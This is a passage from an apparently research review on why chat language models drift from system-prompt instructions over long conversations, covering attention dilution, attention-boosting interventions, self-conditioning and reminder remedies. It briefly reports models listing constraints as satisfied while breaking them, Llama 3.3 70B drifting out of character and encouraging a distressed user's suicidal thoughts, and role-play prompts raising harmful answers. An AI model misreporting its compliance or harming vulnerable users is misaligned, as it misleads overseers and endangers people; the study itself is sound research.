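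The main experiment used 400 pairs of short prompts that differed by one word or were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang averaged the offset over eight continuations and compared it with the variation between continuations, because a trace much smaller than that variation is hard to detect. The table gives the average α for three models.

| Model | First layer, untrained | Deepest layer measured, untrained | First layer, trained | Deepest layer measured, trained |
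|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first few layers, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models and between 0.2 and 0.5 in untrained ones. Training therefore makes the prompt's effect fade faster with distance in these networks. In the deepest layer of Pythia-160m, increasing the distance a hundredfold leaves about 19% of the offset in the untrained model and 5% in the trained one.

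A bigger difference between the prompts left a larger trace, but the trace didn't fade more slowly. In the deepest layer of the trained Pythia-160m, it faded at about the same rate for unrelated sentences (α = 0.70) as for sentences that differed by one word (α = 0.69), and somewhat more slowly for paraphrases (α = 0.59).

The later text also affects the rate. When Xiang shuffled its sentences, α for one-word changes fell from 0.60 to 0.48 in the deepest layer of the trained Pythia-1b, so the number of tokens alone doesn't set the rate in a trained model. Shuffling made no difference in the untrained Pythia-160m. Coherent text may displace the prompt by giving the later layers more relevant recent material to attend to, but Xiang didn't test this explanation.

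Dilution fits Xiang's direct measurements of attention better than it fits the chats of Li and colleagues. In the first layer of the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt fell on average in proportion to 1/*t* up to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% in either direction. Xiang argues that dilution also explains the drift that Li and colleagues found. But Xiang's texts had no change of speaker, and dilution doesn't explain why attention in the chats stayed level within a reply and dropped between replies.

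### A bound that applies only at enormous lengths

Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually vanish. For a model with *L* layers and prompts of at most *P* tokens, the offset after the final layer satisfies

$$\text{offset}(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where *C* depends on the model's weights. The proof relies on normalisation to keep attention scores within a fixed range. It also assumes that the vectors entering the normalisation steps don't come too close to zero, which held in the texts that Xiang checked.

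The logarithms come from repeated averaging. After the first layer, a later token differs between the two runs only because of what it took directly from the prompt, so the difference is at most a constant times *P*/*t*. In the second layer, the token also averages over earlier tokens of the continuation. These already differ between the runs by up to a constant times *P*, *P*/2, *P*/3 and so on, and the average of these numbers is about *P* ln *t*/*t*. Each further layer averages again and can add another factor of ln *t*.

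The bound puts almost no constraint on trained models at realistic lengths. Its constant contains *e* raised to the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median spread is 17 to 18, which makes this factor more than ten million, and in deeper layers it is far larger. Even if *C* and *P* were both 1, the bound for a 12-layer network would fall below 1 only after about $10^{19}$ tokens. The theorem is therefore consistent with the measured rates of 0.55 to 0.7 but doesn't predict them.

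It also doesn't cover every design. With Scalable-Softmax, for example, the scores have no fixed limit, and Xiang expects such models to retain their prompt longer.

### Mixing helps preserve the prompt

A later token can receive the prompt's content directly or through the tokens in between. Xiang shows how much can arrive through those intermediate tokens by solving a simplified network in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens.

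Suppose two 30-token prompts differ by 1 at every position, and we look at a token 1,000 positions after the prompt. Each layer multiplies the average offset it gathers by 0.66, the value that best fits the first two layers of the untrained Pythia-1b. Over two layers, direct reading contributes 0.038 to the later token's offset, and the relay adds 0.045 in the second layer alone. With a separately fitted multiplier for each layer, the simplified network closely reproduces the fading in all fifteen layers that Xiang measured in that model.

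Xiang also separated the two routes in Pythia-160m. Before training, the relay accounted for 73% of the squared offset in the second layer at the end of the text, and 97% in the deepest. The relayed part hardly faded there, with an α of 0.01, compared with 0.68 for the part read directly.

This is the opposite of what the simple clustering explanation of drift predicts. The relay is the same kind of averaging that makes tokens alike in the clustering theorems. The prompt's trace lasts longest in an untrained network, where attention is almost even and this averaging copies the trace into all the later tokens. The tokens become more alike partly because they all carry information from the prompt. Clustering could still do harm if it erased distinctions that later layers need in order to use that information, but the averaging itself slows the loss of the prompt.

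Training weakens the relay early. Between about 0.3 and 1 billion training tokens, α in the deepest layer of Pythia-160m rose from 0.41 to 0.68. By then, the α of the relayed part had reached 0.38, and the heads had begun to concentrate their attention on fewer tokens. The first token still received at most 0.003 of the attention in the layers Xiang measured, so attention sinks can't have started the change. They may still limit mixing later in training.

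By the end of training, the two routes are harder to tell apart. In the deepest layer, α was 0.41 for the direct part and 0.23 for the relayed part, but 0.63 for their sum, which fades faster than either part because the two partly cancel. Xiang treats only the sum as reliable at this stage, so the clearest evidence that training weakens the relay comes from the earlier phase.

### Cancelling the dilution

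If dilution causes the fading, cancelling it should preserve the offset. To test this, Xiang added

$$s \ln\frac{q+1}{P}$$

to the score that a later token at position *q* gives each prompt token except the first. With *s* = 1, this exactly offsets the prompt's falling share under even attention. For a 30-token prompt and a token at position 3,000, it multiplies the exponential of each boosted score by about 100.

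As a placebo, Xiang gave a boost of the same average strength to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for the deepest layer of the trained Pythia-160m, along with the change in perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Strength *s* | α, boost on prompt | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
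| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The placebo also slowed the fading a little. Xiang attributes this to the relay, since the boosted tokens came right after the prompt and had already absorbed some of it. Boosting the prompt itself had a much larger effect. At full strength, it cut α from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained network. Tuning the boost separately for each head also stopped the fading in the deepest layer of the trained network, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, so that network was no longer working normally.

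Xiang concludes that the offset fades in these networks only if dilution weakens attention to the prompt. The placebo supports this, because it distorted the model's attention in a similar way but preserved much less of the offset. The result is partly to be expected, though, since a model that has to keep attending to its prompt will have vectors that still depend on the prompt's content.

The higher perplexity also shows that retaining the prompt made the model's predictions worse in this experiment, where the continuations were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts. In a small preliminary run, a full boost raised perplexity by 14.0% on human-written text but by only 8.3% on text the model had generated from the prompt. Unlike these prompts, a system prompt stays relevant throughout a conversation. Chat training may teach a model to retain it, but Xiang measured offsets only in models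 without such training.

### Answering only in French

Xiang then tried the boost on chat-trained models, with nearly the same instruction the French chatbot had. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to answer only in French and write 2,048 tokens. Boosting with *s* = 0.5 raised the share of its answers that were entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

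As a side effect of the boost, the share of the 1.5B model's answers that talked about the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test partly caused this by making the model continue to a fixed length, so much of that text was filler written after the story had ended.

A second test was closer to an ordinary chat. The 1.5B model wrote a story over eight turns, with the user asking in English for the next chapter. The model could end each reply naturally. Xiang compared the growing boost with a constant one of the same average strength, in 32 conversations per condition.

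| Boost | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Growing with length, weaker | 84% |
| Growing with length, stronger | 91% |
| Constant, weaker | 84% |
| Constant, stronger | 88% |

Even the largest gain is only four conversations out of 32, so Xiang describes the differences as trends. Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps, whether or not that extra attention increases as the conversation gets longer.

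The result for the constant boost is some evidence against the idea that fading attention causes the drift. If adherence fell because attention faded, a boost designed to offset the fading should work better than a constant one. The timing doesn't fit well either. Without a boost, the share of French fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 in later turns, but it didn't collapse as the prompt became a smaller part of the context. Attention to the instruction may have been too low from the start. However, with so few conversations, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of the growing boost.

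*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory in which boosting attention to the instruction works even if that attention hasn't faded. In this theory, the instruction and the rest of the text act as competing rules. The model breaks the instruction when other rules dominate, and extra attention gives the instruction more weight against them. Such competition can occur in a short prompt too, so a successful boost doesn't show that attention had declined.

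French can also persist when the text shows little other trace of the prompt. Xiang let models write freely from pairs of prompts and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of text which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still distinguish prompts in different languages with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt.

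Yet when the same text followed both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language faded almost as fast as the trace of a single changed word. The language therefore seems to persist mainly through the generated text, where each French sentence makes another one likely. Even so, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts that Qwen wrote for each scene switched language. A French chatbot may need its system prompt most when something interrupts the pattern, such as a question in English.

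### Attention weights are a poor guide to influence

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, an attention sink whose value vector has length 0.01, and 0.05 to the prompt token "French", whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes 0.006 and "French" contributes 0.05. If half of the sink's weight moves to the latest message, the prompt's total weight drops from 0.65 to 0.35, but its contribution falls from 0.056 to 0.053.

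The total that Li and colleagues tracked may include such a sink, so some of the drops they found could be of this harmless kind. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted how fast the offset faded, but only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, the attention weights didn't capture the relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, separate attention from behaviour more clearly. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a command-line tool that always failed. Once the model had tried the tool at least five times and its uncertainty had risen, they inserted a message. They then measured how much attention the model's next tokens gave the message and how often the model gave up on the task.

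| Inserted message | Attention to the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, with the words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew the most attention but didn't change how often the model gave up. A scrambled message gives the model nothing clear to act on, so this result doesn't show that attention is unimportant. The two coherent reassuring messages are a fairer comparison. The impersonal one drew slightly more attention but had much less effect, perhaps because "The option to stop is available" is less direct than "You can stop if you want".

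Santana and Vico measured attention in only one of the model's 32 layers, and 24 of the others use a different kind of attention. The messages were also new text near the end of the context, not a system prompt at the start. The experiment shows that a total attention weight can be misleading, but not how attention to a long-standing instruction changes.

Raising attention can also have no effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of all articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks. At the strongest setting, those tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. Predictions didn't improve reliably in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and they seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though that model had only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly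 cancelled out.

These null results are weak evidence about instructions, because a model usually needs much less information later from a comma than from an instruction like "Always reply in French". Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

They also argue that a model's loss of attention with distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but their figures don't clearly support this. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2. In a retrieval test at 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. The model that lost the least attention did best. Within OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, accuracy rose with distance while attention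 fell, but the facts were farther apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella et al., 2026) tested whether low attention to the prompt can warn that a model's output is deteriorating. Attention fell with length. It was close to zero throughout when the input had 1,446 tokens, and much higher when it had 192. But low attention was a poor warning sign. When a highly repetitive answer was randomly paired with one that wasn't, the repetitive answer had the lower attention in only 31% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

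Marwah and colleagues nevertheless give attention the largest weight in their combined warning score, arguing that it reflects instruction following most directly. They don't test that claim. The outcome they measured was repetition in answers of up to 120 tokens, and a model can break an instruction without repeating itself.

### From fading attention to broken instructions

In the *SEQUOR* benchmark, accuracy recovered whenever a new instruction replaced the old one, even at turn 41. Dilution alone can't explain this, because if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a new instruction at turn 41 would get as small a share as an equally long one from turn 1. Attention that declines with distance from the instruction could explain the recovery, and trained heads and position encodings can favour recent text in this way.

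The attention a model gives an instruction may depend as much on the current request as on how far back the instruction is. In most of the failures that Zhu and Yuan studied, the model could still restate the rule it had broken. A question about the rule produces attention queries that match it, while a request for the next chapter of a story may not. A model could therefore give the rule little attention while breaking it, even though it could easily retrieve the rule when asked.

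The causal evidence so far best supports the limited claim that more attention to an instruction improves adherence in some models. This holds for Xiang's two Qwen models and for LLaMA2-chat-70B, where Li and colleagues used split-softmax to raise attention to the prompt. The evidence that the prompt's trace fades comes from other models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training. Nobody seems to have measured fading and adherence in the same conversations, by tracking what the prompt contributes directly and through the relay up to the turn where the model breaks its instruction.

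## What else makes models depart from instructions they can still read?

A model can break an instruction even if its attention to that instruction hasn't faded. A later request may conflict with the instruction, or the model may imitate flaws in its own earlier replies, keep relying on a wrong early guess, or take on a different character as the conversation develops. Attention dilution can occur alongside any of these, so the most useful experiments vary a conversation's content while keeping its length about the same.

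### Competing requests

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark in which a model develops a research proposal from a brief. Each of the 38 briefs contains five to eight hard constraints, such as a spending limit, and a few forbidden moves. Over six turns, the user keeps asking for more, with messages such as "Make it more novel". In a control version, the user only writes "Continue.", and in another, the model writes the whole proposal in a single reply. The results cover 2,116 runs with seven models.

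After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Nearly all the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers hit a length limit. With a higher limit, it made no errors.

The proposals were much less faithful. The table shows how often a model under pressure restated the constraints correctly but stretched or violated at least one in its final proposal. The last column compares pressure with a single reply on a scale from 0 to 4.

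| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Change in adherence (Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | −0.70 |

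The percentages depend heavily on the judge, and they don't measure drift, because a model can also break a constraint in its first reply. GPT-5.4 did about as well under pressure as in a single reply. In a pilot with coding tasks, Flash-Lite broke a constraint in 19 of 20 single replies and in 16 of 20 runs under pressure. About 91% of the breaches that Opus counted were mild, with scores that indicated a stretched constraint rather than an outright violation.

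Human raters, who didn't know which model or version they were reading, confirmed that pressure increases violations. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-reply proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. They marked 61 of 486 constraints as stretched or violated, compared with 26 for the automated judge.

The number of turns doesn't explain the effect. Adherence was about 0.33 points lower under pressure than with "Continue.", and adjusting for the length of the proposal hardly changed the difference. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals with a breach jumped from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then rose more slowly to 86.8% by turn 5. The control conversations also grew at turn 2 but showed no such jump. This is evidence against dilution, which could also cause an early jump because a prompt's share of evenly spread attention falls fastest at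 the start.

A model that correctly restates the constraints can still find them in its context when asked, but it may not have attended to them when it wrote the proposal. Leins and colleagues cite a similar gap in role-play, where models answer in character when asked directly but drift out of character in free conversation.

The final proposals provide slightly stronger evidence, because the prompts told the models to include a checklist of the constraints. Kruthof examined 282 cases of a stretched or violated constraint in five of the models. In at least 72%, the model listed the constraint in its own checklist and never marked it as broken. So the model often wrote out the constraint in the same reply that broke it, though it may have filled in the checklist without checking anything. Researchers could test whether a constraint was active by changing it and measuring how much the model's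 internal vectors change while it writes the proposal.

An experiment could separate competing requests from dilution by putting the brief, a first proposal and the request for novelty into a short prompt, then adding more and more irrelevant text. If the requests compete, the model should break constraints even without the extra text, whereas dilution should make it break them more often as the text grows. Kruthof's longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, but this is weak evidence against dilution, because dilution depends on the number of tokens, not the size of the window.

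### Copying earlier replies

A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. The scripted conversations already suggested this, since models complied more often after compliant replies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested it over many more turns in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. A model that is right on 99% of turns has a 37% chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake, so it can fail a long task even if its accuracy never drops. The researchers therefore measured accuracy at each turn, counting an answer as correct if it updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy still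 fell as the number of turns grew.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. With an error-free history, small models still did worse than at turn 1, so the longer context did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Dilution can't explain the drop, because the histories had the same number of turns and the same format.

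Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. The task is also artificial, and it tests whether models get totals right, not whether they follow instructions. But the French chatbot could stop following its rule in the same way.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of content and length in more varied tasks. The researchers took completed conversations, replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the model write the last one again. In 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match each original reply's word count, the gain was 0.068. If dilution were the problem, the shorter replacements should have helped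 noticeably more. The comparison is imperfect because a model may give less attention to repeated filler than to ordinary text.

A model's earlier replies can also help it. Across all 2,973 conversations, the average gain was only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where the model may need its earlier work. In a set of conversations that had gone badly, the researchers also replaced one reply at a time. About 58% of the replacements changed nothing, and a reply's distance from the end made almost no difference. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a reply received didn't predict whether replacing it would help.

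*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls the same problem in real conversations "context pollution", in which reasoning errors, invented facts and stylistic habits carry over from one reply to the next. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text.

### Early guesses that persist

Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model might answer three hours. If the user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the correct answer becomes five hours, and the model has to discard its first answer.

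Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on problems like this and on five other kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower when the information arrived one piece at a time than when the original request came in a single message. When all the pieces came together as a list, performance was 95% of the original level, so rewording the request as separate pieces did little harm. When the team repeated the test with newer models in early 2026, the average loss was still 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

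The models often answered too soon. In coding and mathematics, they scored 30.9 out of 100 when their first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Harder problems might lead to earlier guesses, so this doesn't prove that guessing caused the failures. But the models could try again after each new message, so an early guess shouldn't have lowered their scores if they could discard it. Even the correct programs were 27% longer when the request came in pieces, which suggests that they still contained parts of earlier attempts.

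Three further results are hard to explain by dilution:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the request was split into just two messages.
- Neither model did clearly worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. The conversation grew as usual, but new sentences didn't make the earlier translations wrong.
- Repeating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it reached when it received the list without the earlier conversation.

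In the last case, the newest message contained the whole request, so the model didn't need to look back. The remaining gap must come from something else in the transcript, and the model's old guesses are a likely cause. A direct test would be to replace an early guess with a clarifying question of the same length. Performance should recover if the guess caused the failure, and stay the same if dilution did.

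Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the losses come from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not from a lack of ability. That gap could explain why the model's first guess is wrong, but not why the model keeps relying on it after the user has supplied the missing facts.

These failures also differ from instruction drift in that the models in these tests started without the full request. The French chatbot has its complete instruction from the start and follows it at first.

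### Leaving the assistant character

Developers train chat models to behave by default as a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw the models away from that character. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each model, they averaged the internal vectors over its replies in each role, then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's average vector lies along it, the more the model is acting as its usual assistant.

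The models then talked with simulated users for up to 15 turns. They stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to a prompt can't have caused the movement. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests that a model responds mainly to what the user has just written. Its character can still seem to drift if the user's messages change gradually.

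Leaving the assistant character can be dangerous. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a larger test, models first answered a harmless question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. Models further from the assistant character gave harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

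The chatbots told to be sarcastic or cold moved the opposite way, back towards their default style. Both results make sense if recent messages influence which character the model plays. An ordinary chat makes the model more likely to play the assistant, while an emotional or philosophical one may make it more likely to play another character.

The axis doesn't measure adherence to instructions in general. The French chatbot, for example, could switch to English and still be a typical assistant. To test whether changes of character make models break instructions, one could use the same system prompt in coding and therapy conversations of equal token length. Adherence should fall by similar amounts in both if dilution alone is the cause, and further in the therapy conversations if changes of character contribute.

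### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a limited level instead of getting steadily worse. At each turn, they compare the tested model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. The difference is the divergence $D_t$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. They propose that it changes according to

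$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic push, $\eta_t$ is random noise of limited size and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the push, they fit a straight line, $a + bD_t$. If *b* is between −1 and 0, and there is no noise and no reminder, then

$$D_t = D^* + (1+b)^t\,(D_0 - D^*), \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

The divergence moves towards $D^*$ from either side, and each step is smaller than the last. Steady decay would instead add the same amount of divergence at every turn.

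The table illustrates both ideas with invented adherence figures that start at 95%. In the second column, the gap between adherence and its final level of 75% halves at every turn. In the third, adherence falls by two points a turn. The last column gives a system prompt's share of attention if attention is spread evenly and each turn is as long as the prompt.

| Turn | Adherence that levels off | Steady decay | Prompt's share of attention |
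|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 91% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 87% | 20% |
| 8 | 75% | 79% | 11% |
| 16 | 75% | 63% | 6% |
| 32 | 75% | 31% | 3% |

Levelling off is easy to distinguish from steady decay after 16 turns, but harder to distinguish from dilution. The prompt's share of attention keeps falling, but by only three percentage points between turns 16 and 32. If adherence followed that share, it might appear to level off.

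In one experiment, Dongre and colleagues told models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user increasingly asked for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, each model's divergence fluctuated around its own level rather than growing steadily. The results were similar when models played customers of a shop or an airline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level of divergence was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

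This is weaker evidence for an equilibrium than it seems. The estimate relies on a negative *b*, but numbers that vary randomly around a fixed average also produce one, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. GPT-4.1 received the same conversation, so the divergence between the models wouldn't show any drift they shared. The tested models were fairly small and old, and the conversations were short.

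The paper's general bound also needs correcting. It limits the distance between the divergence and its equilibrium to the sum of two terms. The first is the starting distance, multiplied at every turn by λ, which is between 0 and 1, so this term shrinks towards zero. The second is the largest possible noise minus the average strength of the reminders, all divided by 1 − λ. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative and the sum eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. Strong reminders could still lower the equilibrium, but the bound doesn't prove it.

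Even a real plateau wouldn't identify the cause of drift, because copying earlier mistakes can also produce drift that levels off. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of its replies when its history contains no violations, and that this rate rises by half the share of earlier replies that broke the rule. The rate then settles at 10%, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. If the rate rises by 0.9 times that share instead, it settles at 50%.

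Other measurements differ in when adherence declines. In DriftBench, Flash-Lite's adherence fell mostly at turn 2 and then stayed roughly level. The simulated students with ADHD also changed most at the start, but their symptoms were still fading at turn 28.

One could test whether drift comes from dilution or settles at a stable equilibrium by waiting until adherence has levelled off and then having the user paste in a long, irrelevant document. This adds thousands of tokens but only one turn. If dilution causes the drift, adherence should fall again and stay lower. If drift has a stable equilibrium that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, adherence should stay near its earlier level or return to it within a few turns.

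## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

Each explanation of drift suggests a remedy. If attention to the instruction fades, increasing that attention should help, and if a model copies its own mistakes, correcting them should help. Repeating the instruction is the simplest remedy and among the most dependable. But it changes several things at once, so its success is weak evidence for any particular cause.

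### When to remind a model and what to tell it

Leins and colleagues tested reminders on their simulated students with ADHD. Some reminders repeated the whole description of the student, about 160 words. Others, about 20 words long, only told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. The reminders came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever a check, run every four turns, found that the symptom rating had moved at least about 4.3 points from its level at turn 4.

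In another version, a separate model monitored the conversation, compared the student's latest ratings with those from turn 4, and wrote reminders of two to four sentences about what to change. The software showed each reminder to the monitored model for one reply and then removed it.

| Reminder | Timing | Median number of reminders | Rating at turn 28 | Slowing of drift after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
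| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | After drift | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored | After drift | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

The ratings all started between 26 and 28. Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it led to more reminders. The full description worked better than the short reminder overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either the severe or the moderate persona alone.

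The tailored reminders worked best by far. However, the monitor received ratings of the same 18 symptoms used to score the result, so it may have tailored its reminders to the test. Even with these reminders, the rating fell by almost 8 points, mostly before the first one.

The short reminder is more informative about the cause. It mentions no symptoms, so it could only work if the model still had access to the original description. Its effect wasn't statistically significant for the moderate persona, though.

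The effect also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by 0.8 points on average over four turns that included a full description, and fell by 5.2 over four turns without one. The 5.2 includes the steep initial decline, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, if the model mainly copied its own earlier replies, a reply written under a reminder should have helped keep later ones in character.

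### Why a successful reminder doesn't identify the cause

Suppose a user adds "Remember to reply in French" to the twentieth message, and the model starts replying in French again. Three changes could each explain the recovery: the instruction is now close to the reply, the model can attend to it in two places, and its repetition signals that the language matters.

One could separate them by moving the instruction without repeating it, raising attention to the original without adding any text, or adding a reminder that doesn't mention French. Nobody seems to have run all three tests on the same conversations, but Robinette and colleagues compared several remedies that differ in useful ways. In their test, all the earlier replies followed the instruction except one, which they planted five turns before the end. Whenever the model broke the instruction after that, they applied the remedy again.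 The table shows how often the final reply complied in 50-turn conversations.

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 31.8% |
| Repeat the instruction | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Repeat it and explain the mistake | 60.7% | 75.7% |
| Rewrite the faulty reply | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| Repeat, explain and show a corrected reply | 52.5% | 72.1% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 58.9% | 79.3% |
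| Fix the instruction's share of attention | 38.9% | 81.2% |

In Gemma 2 27B, rewriting faulty replies helped much less than repeating the instruction. Rewriting removes the bad examples but leaves the instruction far back in the context, while repeating the instruction brings it closer but leaves the bad examples in place. Copying earlier faulty replies therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure here, though the model had few of them to copy.

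Shortening the context also added little. Summarising the conversation and repeating the instruction scored only three points higher than repeating the instruction in the full conversation. If length did much harm other than making the instruction harder for the model to access, the gap should have been larger.

Gemma 7B gained little from any remedy, and rewriting helped it as much as repeating. In another experiment, this model and Llama 3 8B followed a rule after a series of compliant replies even when the conversation never stated the rule. Copying may therefore matter more in these smaller models. It can also cause reminders to lower compliance. This happened with Gemma 7B when the reminders showed a corrected reply along with the instruction, mainly because some rules banned certain words and the reminders kept repeating them.

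### Raising attention while the model runs

The last row of the table comes from a method that changes only attention. The model computes one attention output from the instruction, $a_{\text{instr}}$, and another from the rest of the context, $a_c$, and combines them as

$$a = 0.6\,a_{\text{instr}} + 0.4\,a_c$$

The instruction keeps its 60% share however long the conversation gets, so later text can't dilute it. The method doesn't move or repeat the instruction. Its success in Gemma 2 27B is therefore better evidence for an attention problem than a successful reminder would be. But Robinette and colleagues didn't boost an unrelated stretch of text as a control. The method also often made Gemma 7B fail to answer at all, which lowered its compliance.

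Split-softmax, the method of Li and colleagues, is gentler. Let π be the total attention weight that a token gives the system prompt. The method replaces each weight $a_j$ with

$$a'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,a_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[6pt] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,a_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The prompt's new share is $\pi^k$, and the weights still add up to 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32 and a share of 0.01 becomes 0.10. The boost is stronger when the prompt has less attention, but it only slows the fading. When the original share falls to a tenth, the boosted share still falls to about a third.

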